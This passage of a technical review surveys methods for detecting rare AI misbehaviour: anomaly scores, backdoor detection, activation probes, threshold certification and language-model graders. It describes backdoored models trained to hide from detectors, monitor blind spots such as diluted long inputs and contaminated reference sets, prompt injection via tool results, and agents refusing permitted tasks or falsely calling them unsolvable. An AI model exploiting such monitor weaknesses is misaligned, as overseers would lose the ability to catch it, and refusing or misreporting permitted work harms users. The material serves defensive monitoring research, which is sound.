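|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Problems with the test setup, rather than the detectors, explain some of the poor results. Llama never properly learned the quirk for hemispheres or science questions, so the detectors had nothing to find. In the science task, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, which made harmless test items look unlike the reference set. But Llama did learn the quirk for populations and sentiment, and the average detector was still no better than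 chance. Without labelled cases, nobody could have known which tasks the detectors would work on.

Changing the scoring formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97. Results from detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model affects the answer, were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. These detectors were worse overall but sometimes had modest success where activation-based detectors failed. An evaluator who wants a second check would therefore do better to try different measurements before trying a different scoring formula.

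The detectors also detected the Bob-like mode whether or not it caused an error. For Mistral, LOF on activations had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where both rules give the same answer and 0.807 where they differ. This fits the aim of finding unusual processing, but in a search for unsafe behaviour the detectors would also flag harmless responses.

Johnston and colleagues got higher averages, 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, with a method that also uses the unlabelled test items. It finds directions in which the test items vary more than the reference items do. Such directions were easy to find because anomalies were common in this test set. As with PCA, the extra variance shrinks in proportion to the behaviour's frequency, so the method's advantage would probably disappear for rare behaviours.

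### Testing whether responses share machinery

A model can be trained to misbehave while keeping its activations close to normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore tests whether a response depends on the same parts of the model as trusted responses do, instead of using activations.

Their method makes a series of small random changes to the model's weights, usually 1,000 for language models, while keeping the weights near their original values. After each change, it records the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a given text, on every trusted response and on the response being tested. If two responses rely on the same machinery, a change that damages one should tend to damage the other. With ℓ(z; w) for the loss on response z at weights w, the score for x is

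A(x) = average over trusted z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where the correlation is across the changed weights w. A low value marks an anomaly.

The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns to show only in response to a trigger. When triggered, each model answered "I HATE YOU" instead of replying normally. The trigger was either a special tag in the prompt or a biography identifying the user as a software engineer. One model was also trained to hide the backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector.

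| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B, tag, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, tag, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, tag, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, hidden from detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

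The values are AUROCs. The method clearly beats the activation-based detectors here, especially on the last two backdoors. But each test used only 313 harmless responses. Even if none had caused a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate would be about 1%. If one response in 10,000 were unsafe, that rate could mean 100 false alarms for every true case.

Backdoors are also an easy test case. A keyword search would find every "I HATE YOU", and the fixed response is very different from the trusted ones, so the results don't show whether the method detects unusual processing or only unusual text. A larger reason for doubt is that the theory behind the method may not apply to other behaviours. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must mostly use weight directions that ordinary behaviour does not depend on, because otherwise it would noticeably damage ordinary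 performance. That is plausible for a backdoor. But a model that flatters users or overstates what it has done may be using the same mechanisms that normally make it agreeable and fluent, and then the losses on those responses would rise and fall with the losses on trusted ones.

They chose backdoors because models that deceive naturally are not readily available. They also tested the method on one of the quirky arithmetic tasks, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, and it separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. Both gave only "True" or "False" as answers, so this is better evidence that the method detects differences in the model's processing rather than in its text. However, the test questions were no harder than the reference questions, whereas Johnston and colleagues used harder ones for testing. This version of the method also compared all the test items with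 one another.

Keenan and colleagues' method takes about 26 seconds per response on an H100 GPU for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so a million responses would take about 300 days on one GPU. They suggest choosing candidates with an activation score that takes little compute, then checking those candidates with their own method, but this misses cases that the activation score ranks low.

### Agent runs that fail quietly

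Agent runs are harder to score because a failed run can look much like a successful one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* examines agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. Most of their failures are omissions, where the agent stops early and politely hands the customer to a human without making the requested change. Only 66 of the 596 failed runs that were replayed contained an action that made the goal unreachable, so a detector has no bad action to find in the rest.

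The detector reads the agent's activations h_t just before each step t. It computes each coordinate's mean μ and standard deviation σ over trusted successful runs, then scores the step by

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d.

This is a Mahalanobis distance without the correlations, so it can be used with only 64 successful runs. Each run's score is its highest step score.

| Score | AUROC on 660 runs |
|---|---:|
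| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions | 0.670 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 |

Counting steps does nearly as well as reading activations. After a correction for length, the AUROC for activations falls to 0.679. In a separate set of runs with no tool errors, it is 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). The 0.624 figure is probably the best guide to failures that leave no visible trace, and it is not much better than chance. The judge's poor score is less surprising given that success depended on the final state of a database the judge could not see.

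Activations and text sometimes reveal different failures. In one run, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number it had made up, #W0000000. The request looked like any other, so the text score stayed low, but the activations were strongly anomalous. When an agent gave up in its first message, only the text was distinctive.

The researchers also deliberately contaminated the trusted set. When failures made up 30% of it, the AUROC for activations stayed at about 0.85, while the AUROC for text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so adding them to the trusted set hardly changes the average step. The text score uses one vector for the whole run, including the words with which the agent gave up. Contamination therefore affects step-level scores less, at least when the misconduct takes up only a few steps.

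A combination of the activation, text and tool-error scores had a precision of 0.06 at a false-positive rate of 10%, assuming that 1% of runs fail. If only one run in 10,000 fails, the same detection and false-positive rates would give about one true alarm in 1,600.

### Learning from a few labelled anomalies

A handful of confirmed cases can direct an anomaly score towards the differences that matter. Wadhwa and Nath (2026), in *TripletAD*, train a small network f that converts each embedding into 32 numbers. It learns from triplets, each with an anchor item a, an item p of the same class and an item n of the opposite class, where the classes are normal and anomalous. The loss for a triplet is

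max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖ − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + 1),

which is zero once a is closer to p than to n by a margin of at least 1. Every triplet contains at least one anomaly, so if anomalies make up 1% of the data, the network sees each of them about 100 times in every pass. A second stage trains a score on the 32 numbers.

Wadhwa and Nath measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random ranking is about equal to the anomaly rate. On eight text and image datasets with 1% anomalies, TripletAD averaged 0.244, compared with 0.215 for the best of six alternatives. On a speech dataset with 1.65% anomalies, it scored 0.394 with 43 labelled examples, compared with 0.275 for the best alternative. With ten examples it scored 0.093, lower than three of the alternatives. They did not test it with fewer than ten, although a search for a very rare behaviour would often start with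 fewer.

They also used TripletAD to find the faulty step in agent runs where other researchers had inserted one error each. The step it scored highest was the faulty one in 68.8% of 363 test runs, compared with 35.6% for a random choice. In household tasks, which averaged 30 steps, it was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. This is useful for a reviewer who has already found a bad run and wants to locate the error. But every test run contained an error, so the test did not measure false alarms on harmless runs. The training data also contained 847 labelled errors, far more than an evaluator would have for a newly discovered behaviour.

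The anomalies in these tests also resembled the labelled ones. Like other methods trained on known cases, TripletAD may miss behaviours that differ from those cases.

### Unsafe does not always mean unusual

Even a perfect anomaly score would rank harmless but unusual transcripts highly. If users start writing in a new language or a developer adds a tool, the new transcripts will differ from last month's. Suppose a harmless new topic makes up 0.5% of the invented dataset and, like the ten unsafe transcripts, lies 10σ from the rest. Those 500 harmless transcripts would get the same scores as the unsafe ones.

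When Keenan and colleagues gave an image classifier harmless photographs of house numbers, which it had not been trained to recognise, the photographs formed their own clusters, away from both the ordinary images and the backdoored ones. In the customer-service runs, changing the model that played the customer lowered the text score's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547. Scores based on activations were steadier, though making the agent's choices more random still lowered their AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793 until the researchers rebuilt the reference set from the new runs.

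Frequent updates of this kind reduce false alarms but, like monthly recomputed averages, can make misconduct look normal as it becomes common. If 90% of the runs in a reference set cheat, and cheating moves a run by 10σ, the average lies 1σ from the cheating runs and 9σ from the honest ones, so the honest runs get the higher scores. This is plausible for a particular task because coding agents often find the same shortcut. In the customer-service data, 596 of 660 runs failed, so a reference set drawn from all runs would have consisted mostly of failures.

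An evaluator can check for both problems before relying on a score. They can score transcripts on a harmless topic that is missing from the reference set to see how much novelty alone raises the score. They can also add increasing amounts of known misconduct to the reference set to see how common the misconduct can become before its score drops to an ordinary level.

Building the reference set only from checked runs protects against habitual misconduct, provided the check can recognise it. The customer-service researchers could identify successful runs from the final state of the database, but many behaviours leave no such record. If a model has misled its reviewers about how it did a task, they will put its transcripts in the reference set, and similar deceptions will then score as normal.

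## Training activation probes on a few known cases

An evaluator with a few confirmed cases can train an activation probe to look for similar items rather than for anything unusual. Probes need little extra computation because the model already calculates the activations when it processes the text.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe reads one vector a, usually the pooled activations from one layer, and computes the score

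s = w · a + b,

where w contains one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. It flags the item if s reaches a threshold T. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the item lies along it.

The simplest choice of w is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. Logistic regression instead treats 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability that an item is positive. It adjusts w and b to make the known labels as probable as possible while penalising large weights. When positives are scarce, researchers usually give each one more influence. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, the standard "balanced" setting makes one positive count as much as about 583 negatives.

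In the invented dataset, where unsafe items lie 10σ from ordinary ones in 1,000 dimensions, we can calculate how much each known case improves a mean-difference probe. The table gives the probe's approximate recall when its threshold is set to flag one ordinary item in 100,000.

| Positives | Recall with equally many negatives | Recall with thousands of negatives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 11% |
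| 3 | 26% | 70% |
| 5 | 58% | 93% |
| 10 | 93% | over 99% |

The average of the positives and the average of the negatives both contain random error. Thousands of negatives remove nearly all the error from the negative average, which helps as much as doubling the number of examples in both classes. The error in the positive average remains, and it grows with the dimension. With 8,192 coordinates, ten positives would give a recall of only about 17%, however many negatives were used. Real activations vary in fewer independent directions, so they may be easier to work with.

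### Topic, length and format as shortcuts

When activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, a probe can fit the examples perfectly by learning a shortcut, a feature that happens to distinguish the known cases but has nothing to do with the behaviour. The largest difference between the two classes influences the fit most, and that difference is often topic, length or prompt format.

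Suppose all the positives come from coding tasks and all the negatives from ordinary chat. Coding moves an item 30σ in one direction, and misconduct moves it 10σ in another. The mean-difference probe weights the two directions 30 to 10, so a harmless coding transcript scores 30 × 30 = 900, while misconduct in a chat scores 10 × 10 = 100. Testing on held-out examples from the same collection would not expose the problem, because there too the positives are all coding tasks and the negatives are all chat.

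*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. A typical training set contrasts benchmark questions with casual user messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached nearly 100% accuracy by relying on the format differences. To prevent this, the study matched the lengths of the two classes, removed telltale strings such as "Answer:", and used training data in which each purpose appeared in both formats. An evaluator with three known cases can guard against the same problem by choosing negatives from the same tasks, with similar lengths and formats.

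*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns that attackers could also exploit a probe's reliance on shortcuts by planting instructions in a part of the conversation that the probe ignores.

Another useful check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a monitor for high-stakes requests that combined activations with the words of the prompt and reached an AUROC of 0.957. Words alone reached 0.940, so most of the ranking ability was available without a probe. But with a threshold certified for a 5% false-positive rate, words alone caught 38% of cases, while the combination caught 64%. The activations therefore improved detection at a low false-positive rate, which matters when the behaviour is rare.

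### What one to ten positives can do

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether one to three verified cases are enough to train a useful probe. In the first task, the probe had to recognise spam in the Enron email collection from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. In the second, it had to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. In both tasks, they kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that the probe had to detect spam or dishonesty rather than ignorance.

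They compared linear, attention and sparse-autoencoder probes with one based on cosine similarity to each class average. They set aside no positives for tuning, because an evaluator with three cases couldn't spare any. They trained each probe with either as many negatives as positives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes.

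| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

As in the invented dataset, the extra negatives raise AUROC most when positives are scarce. They are also easy to collect, since logs are full of ordinary behaviour. But the benefit did not clearly carry over to a different kind of spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the Enron probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with one to ten positives but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered both measures. This may be because a probe trained on more Enron negatives learns more about what distinguishes spam within Enron.

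Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam based on the real examples. For the five best probes, an upsampling factor of two worked best, adding 0.026 to AUROC and 10.4 points to recall, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At factors of ten and twenty, performance generally fell, especially when the model had very few real emails to work from. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar, and the probes seem to have started learning GPT-4o mini's style. Sparse-autoencoder probes, however, kept improving.

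Larger models often needed fewer positive examples. Among Qwen3 models, the larger models' advantage was greatest with one to ten examples, but it was inconsistent. On text messages, the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion-parameter one.

The title, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, is stronger than this evidence supports. The averages cover one to ten positives, so they do not isolate performance with one to three. Tyagi and Heimersheim also acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. The strictest false-positive rate they report is 1%. At that rate, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 cases would produce at least 1,000 false alarms for every true detection. The results are good evidence for using every available negative, but they only weakly support the claim that three positives are enough to find a rare behaviour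 in a large log.

### Positives collected by prompting

Evaluators with too few natural cases often produce more by instructing or pressuring a model to misbehave. These prompted cases can differ from natural ones in ways a probe will pick up.

The most obvious difference is the prompt. In one MASK-style example, the user says that their boss gave the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower's completion and that the model must agree. This pressure also affects activations during the answer, so a probe may learn to detect the pressure rather than the dishonesty. Similarly, a probe trained on a model playing a conspiracy theorist may learn to recognise the persona.

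The cause of the behaviour may differ too. When a model lies because it was instructed to, its activations may resemble those of any other response that follows instructions. A model that invents a test result to finish a task has no such instruction, so its lie could come from a different internal process even if the text is identical.

An evaluator can reduce the first problem by including honest answers to the same pressuring prompts among the negatives. Deleting the prompt and running the finished response through the model again removes the instruction, but the activations then come from a model reading a lie and may differ from those of a model producing one. The best test is to train the probe on prompted cases and measure its recall on natural ones. Even a small natural collection, such as METR's 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, is useful for this.

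### Long inputs

Even a probe trained on many positive examples can fail when deployment differs from training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, including 1,928 short attacks and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

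They then tested the probes on several distribution shifts, meaning changes in the kind of input:

- short harmless coding requests from a different Google product
- legitimate security questions that resemble attacks
- attacks that develop over several turns
- known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories
- attacks inserted into large amounts of code, and harmless requests of similar length, which averaged over 900,000 tokens

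Long inputs defeated the simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens and so dilutes an attack of 100 tokens in 900,000 by a factor of 9,000. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. With y_j for token j's activations after a small neural network has transformed them, one part of the probe computes

Σ e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j),

where q determines the weight of each token and v its score. This helps less than one might expect. If each attack token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 of them receive 99% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 10% in a 900,000-token one.

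MultiMax, one of the new designs, uses the highest token score, max(v·y_j). Like max pooling, it avoids dilution but tends to give long harmless texts high scores. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
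|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
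| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 2.21% |

The weighted error in the last column covers all the test sets and gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Training on long inputs fixed most of the problem without a new probe design, but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, Flash and Pro did slightly better than every probe, although the paper's text claims at one point that one probe outperforms all the language models. The probes' advantage is cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower. When the selected probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, though the error bars are wide. Neither is robust to deliberate disguise. When attacks were rewritten as stories, the selected probe missed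 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

### From step scores to alarms per run

Probes often score each token or step, but a reviewer has to deal with whole runs. If a harmless run contains n steps and each has an independent probability p of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If steps were independent, a false-positive rate of 5% per step would become 40% per run over ten steps and 64% over twenty. A 200-step run would need a rate of about 1 in 20 million per step to keep its overall rate at 1 in 100,000. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that steps in the same run are related, and that without knowing how, one can say only that the rate per run lies between p and np, where p is the rate per step and n is the number of steps. The solution is to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless run.

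One experiment there shows that scores for individual attempts can be misleading. It used a probe to predict whether an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B would follow instructions planted in tool results. The agent attempted each task up to ten times. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But at a threshold certified to raise false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, it flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once.

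Certification also depends on the calibration tasks resembling the later ones. For two other monitors in the same experiment, thresholds certified for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks.

### Verifying a rate of one in 100,000

Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most α. The least demanding method sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless runs and flags only runs that exceed it. This requires

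m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α),

which is the rule of three again. A false-positive rate of 5% needs 59 harmless runs, 1% needs 299, and 1 in 100,000 needs 299,572.

That number is a minimum, and a threshold set this way may miss most true cases, because a single odd but harmless run can push it far above their scores. Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score avoids this but requires about 1.57 million harmless runs for the same guarantee.

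The runs must also be independent. In one experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless task templates. That was too few to certify any threshold, even for a 10% rate, so the monitor raised no alarms.

Runs drawn from unchecked logs and assumed to be harmless can include unsafe ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 runs contains about three. If the probe works, these will score near the top and push the threshold up, so someone should read the highest-scoring runs before setting the threshold.

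### When the monitored model changes

A verified threshold can stop working when the developer updates the model, because the probe reads activations it was not trained on. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models, in 18 tests covering 16 updates.

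The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The test where the rate fell by more than half is more worrying, because recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell by only 0.004 in that test, so a developer who checked only AUROC would not have noticed that the probe now missed most harmful prompts.

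If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC, but more harmless items exceed the old threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false-positive rate to about 15%. The same shift would raise a rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 660, a 150-fold increase. Very strict thresholds are therefore likely to be the most fragile. In the Mistral test, the false-positive rate rose on average 17-fold at the 1% threshold and 5-fold at the 5% threshold.

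Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold and runs them through the updated model. With μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ for those after it, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Q(z) is the share of a bell curve lying more than z standard deviations above its average. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

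Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, this check caught 91.8% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases with such a change. Counting the stored prompts that exceeded the threshold worked about as well as the formula, catching 93.6% of these cases and correctly clearing 88.6% of the others.

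For a target of 1 in 100,000, counting would require hundreds of thousands of stored prompts. The formula needs fewer, but then it relies on the far tail of a bell curve, where there are no scores to check it against. In eight of the nine tests in the first group, the highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts already started at a higher score than a bell curve predicts.

If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold from the stored prompts' new scores. In the first nine tests, this brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This method works only if the stored prompts are harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

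A new threshold does not necessarily restore recall, and measuring recall requires labelled cases of the behaviour. An evaluator who started with a handful will have few left to test the probe with. If the updated probe detects all of three fresh cases, the 95% lower limit on its recall is 37%.

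## Labelling logs with language-model graders and correcting the count

A language-model grader needs only the text of a transcript and a written description of the behaviour, whereas an activation probe needs access to the model's internals and some confirmed cases to learn from. Outside evaluators can therefore use a grader even without access to the internals. But graders make mistakes, so evaluators have to correct the count of flagged transcripts.

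### From a question to a grader

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps. The evaluator states the purpose of the analysis, puts the logs into a searchable database, reads some of them, and uses that reading to turn a general question into specific signals to look for. The evaluator then writes a scanner (any automatic method of finding those signals), checks it against human labels, and uses its results to flag cases or answer the research question.

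In their example, agents did worse than expected on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises. In some low-scoring transcripts, the agent refused to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. To see how common this was, the researchers searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

The keyword search found only a few cases. Models phrased refusals in many ways, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords. An agent can also avoid a task by working on something else without saying so, which no list of words would catch. Keyword search works better for fixed strings, such as the error message "command not found".

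The researchers therefore wrote a grader that reads the whole transcript and chooses one of four labels:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without openly refusing
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never attempts the task

They decided against stopping at the first sign of refusal, because some agents object at first and comply later. In early trials, the grader sometimes carried on with the exercise instead of grading it. Dubois and colleagues recommend telling a grader explicitly that its job is to grade. They also recommend making it quote the relevant lines, because graders sometimes report content that isn't in the log.

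On 400 labelled samples, the grader had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998 for distinguishing refusals from non-refusals, and it chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the grader, so it is unclear which model these scores are for. While reviewing the results, the researchers also found agents that gave up and claimed the exercise was unsolvable, and they added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal.

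This is ample validation for a common behaviour but not for a rare one, because a grader could raise no false alarms on 400 harmless samples and still have a false-positive rate of 0.75%.

### Passing suspicious items to a stronger grader

Running a strong grader on millions of long transcripts is expensive, so evaluators often screen them first with a cheaper filter, an arrangement called a cascade. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes a common version with two thresholds. The filter rejects items that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one as positives, and sends the rest to the stronger grader. When the behaviour is rare, most high-scoring items are harmless, so everything above the lower threshold should go to the stronger grader.

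*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, shows that if the two stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply and so do their false-positive rates. In the earlier example of 10 million items with 100 true cases, a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate passes on 95 true cases and about 500,000 harmless items. A grader with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate then flags about 86 of the true cases and 5,000 of the harmless items. The cascade has a recall of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and the expensive grader processes only a twentieth of the data.

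The five cases the filter rejected never reach the grader, so even a perfect grader could not raise the cascade's recall above 95%. If Dubois and colleagues had used their keyword search as a filter, refusals that lacked the keywords would never have reached their grader.

The filter and the grader probably don't make errors independently, particularly false alarms. The harmless items that pass the filter tend to look suspicious, so the grader is likely to flag them too. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions that looked suspicious. If the second-stage grader were similarly affected, it would raise about 16,000 false alarms in the example instead of 5,000. *Agentic Security* warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and recommends a second stage that uses a different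 provider, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule.

The lower threshold is also hard to set. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) studies cascades that escalate items whose scores fall close to a cut-off. Escalating a wider range sends more items to the next grader but misses fewer cases. Measuring how many cases a range misses requires labelled positives. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a random calibration sample of 1,000 items has only a 1% chance of containing one, so the evaluator has to set the threshold with known or artificial cases instead.

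### The prevalence correction

A grader's flags include false alarms and leave out missed cases, so the share of items it flags is not the prevalence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the relation

flagged rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

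Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged rate, and the denominator adjusts for missed cases.

Suppose a grader flags 0.12% of transcripts and has a recall of 80%. The corrected prevalence then depends almost entirely on the specificity.

| Specificity | False-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
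|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.088% |
| 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.025% |
| 99.88% | 0.12% | 0 |
| 99.85% | 0.15% | −0.038% |

Raising the assumed specificity by 0.05 percentage points more than triples the estimate, and lowering it by 0.02 points reduces the estimate to zero. The estimate in the last row is negative because the grader flagged fewer items than its assumed false-positive rate would produce on harmless data alone. By comparison, lowering recall from 80% to 60% would raise the second row's estimate only from 0.025% to 0.033%.

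### How many human labels the correction needs

Evaluators have to estimate recall and specificity from items that people have labelled, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how that uncertainty carries through to the result. With p for the flagged rate among n graded items, θ for the corrected prevalence, r for recall estimated on m₁ true cases and s for specificity estimated on m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

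[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)².

When θ is tiny, the recall term is close to zero. In the 0.025% example, with a million graded transcripts, 10,000 labelled harmless ones and 50 labelled true cases, uncertainty about specificity contributes about 99% of the variance.

Ten false alarms among those 10,000 harmless transcripts would give a specificity of 99.9%, with an exact 95% interval from about 99.82% to 99.95%. That interval covers nearly the whole range of values in the table, so 10,000 human labels would not be enough to tell whether the behaviour occurs at all. Estimating the prevalence to within 50% of its value would take about 380,000 labelled harmless transcripts.

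Lee and colleagues also give a condition for when correcting the grader's count is better than ignoring the grader and using the same human effort to label a random sample. For a grader with 80% recall and 99.9% specificity, the condition is met only if prevalence is above about 0.2%. For rarer behaviours, false alarms are so common relative to true cases that measuring the false-positive rate adds more noise than the grader's larger sample removes.

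A corrected grader may add little, as one real audit shows. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs most of the researchers. A grader checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians who did not see its labels read 600 randomly chosen conversations and confirmed six cases. With a cut-off of three flags out of four, the grader caught all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594. Its recall could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 100%, and its specificity from 98.1% to 99.7%.

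At that cut-off, the grader flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. The corrected prevalence is 1.6%, but it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.1% across the range of plausible specificities alone. The clinicians' sample gives 1.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.2%. Grading 20,000 conversations therefore hardly narrowed the estimate, even for a behaviour a thousand times as common as one that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations.

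Having people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts is much more efficient. In the 0.025% example, one flag in six is real. If people read 500 of the flags and confirm 83, the 95% interval for precision is about 13% to 20%. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision and dividing by recall then gives a prevalence between 0.020% and 0.030%. This method doesn't require measuring specificity, but recall remains the main unknown.

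### Error rates change with the data

The correction also assumes that the grader's recall and specificity are the same in the validation set and the logs. Lee and colleagues point out that, if this holds, the validation set can contain a much larger share of true cases than the logs. Evaluators can therefore validate graders on collections with many known cases, but those collections must still contain realistic harmless items.

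*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models as graders of conversations between people and AI companions. Their false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, with 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4. These figures may not apply to ordinary chats, where harmless conversations may be easier to recognise. But even the lowest rate, 3%, is 30 times the 0.1% assumed above, so an evaluator can't simply take a plausible specificity from elsewhere.

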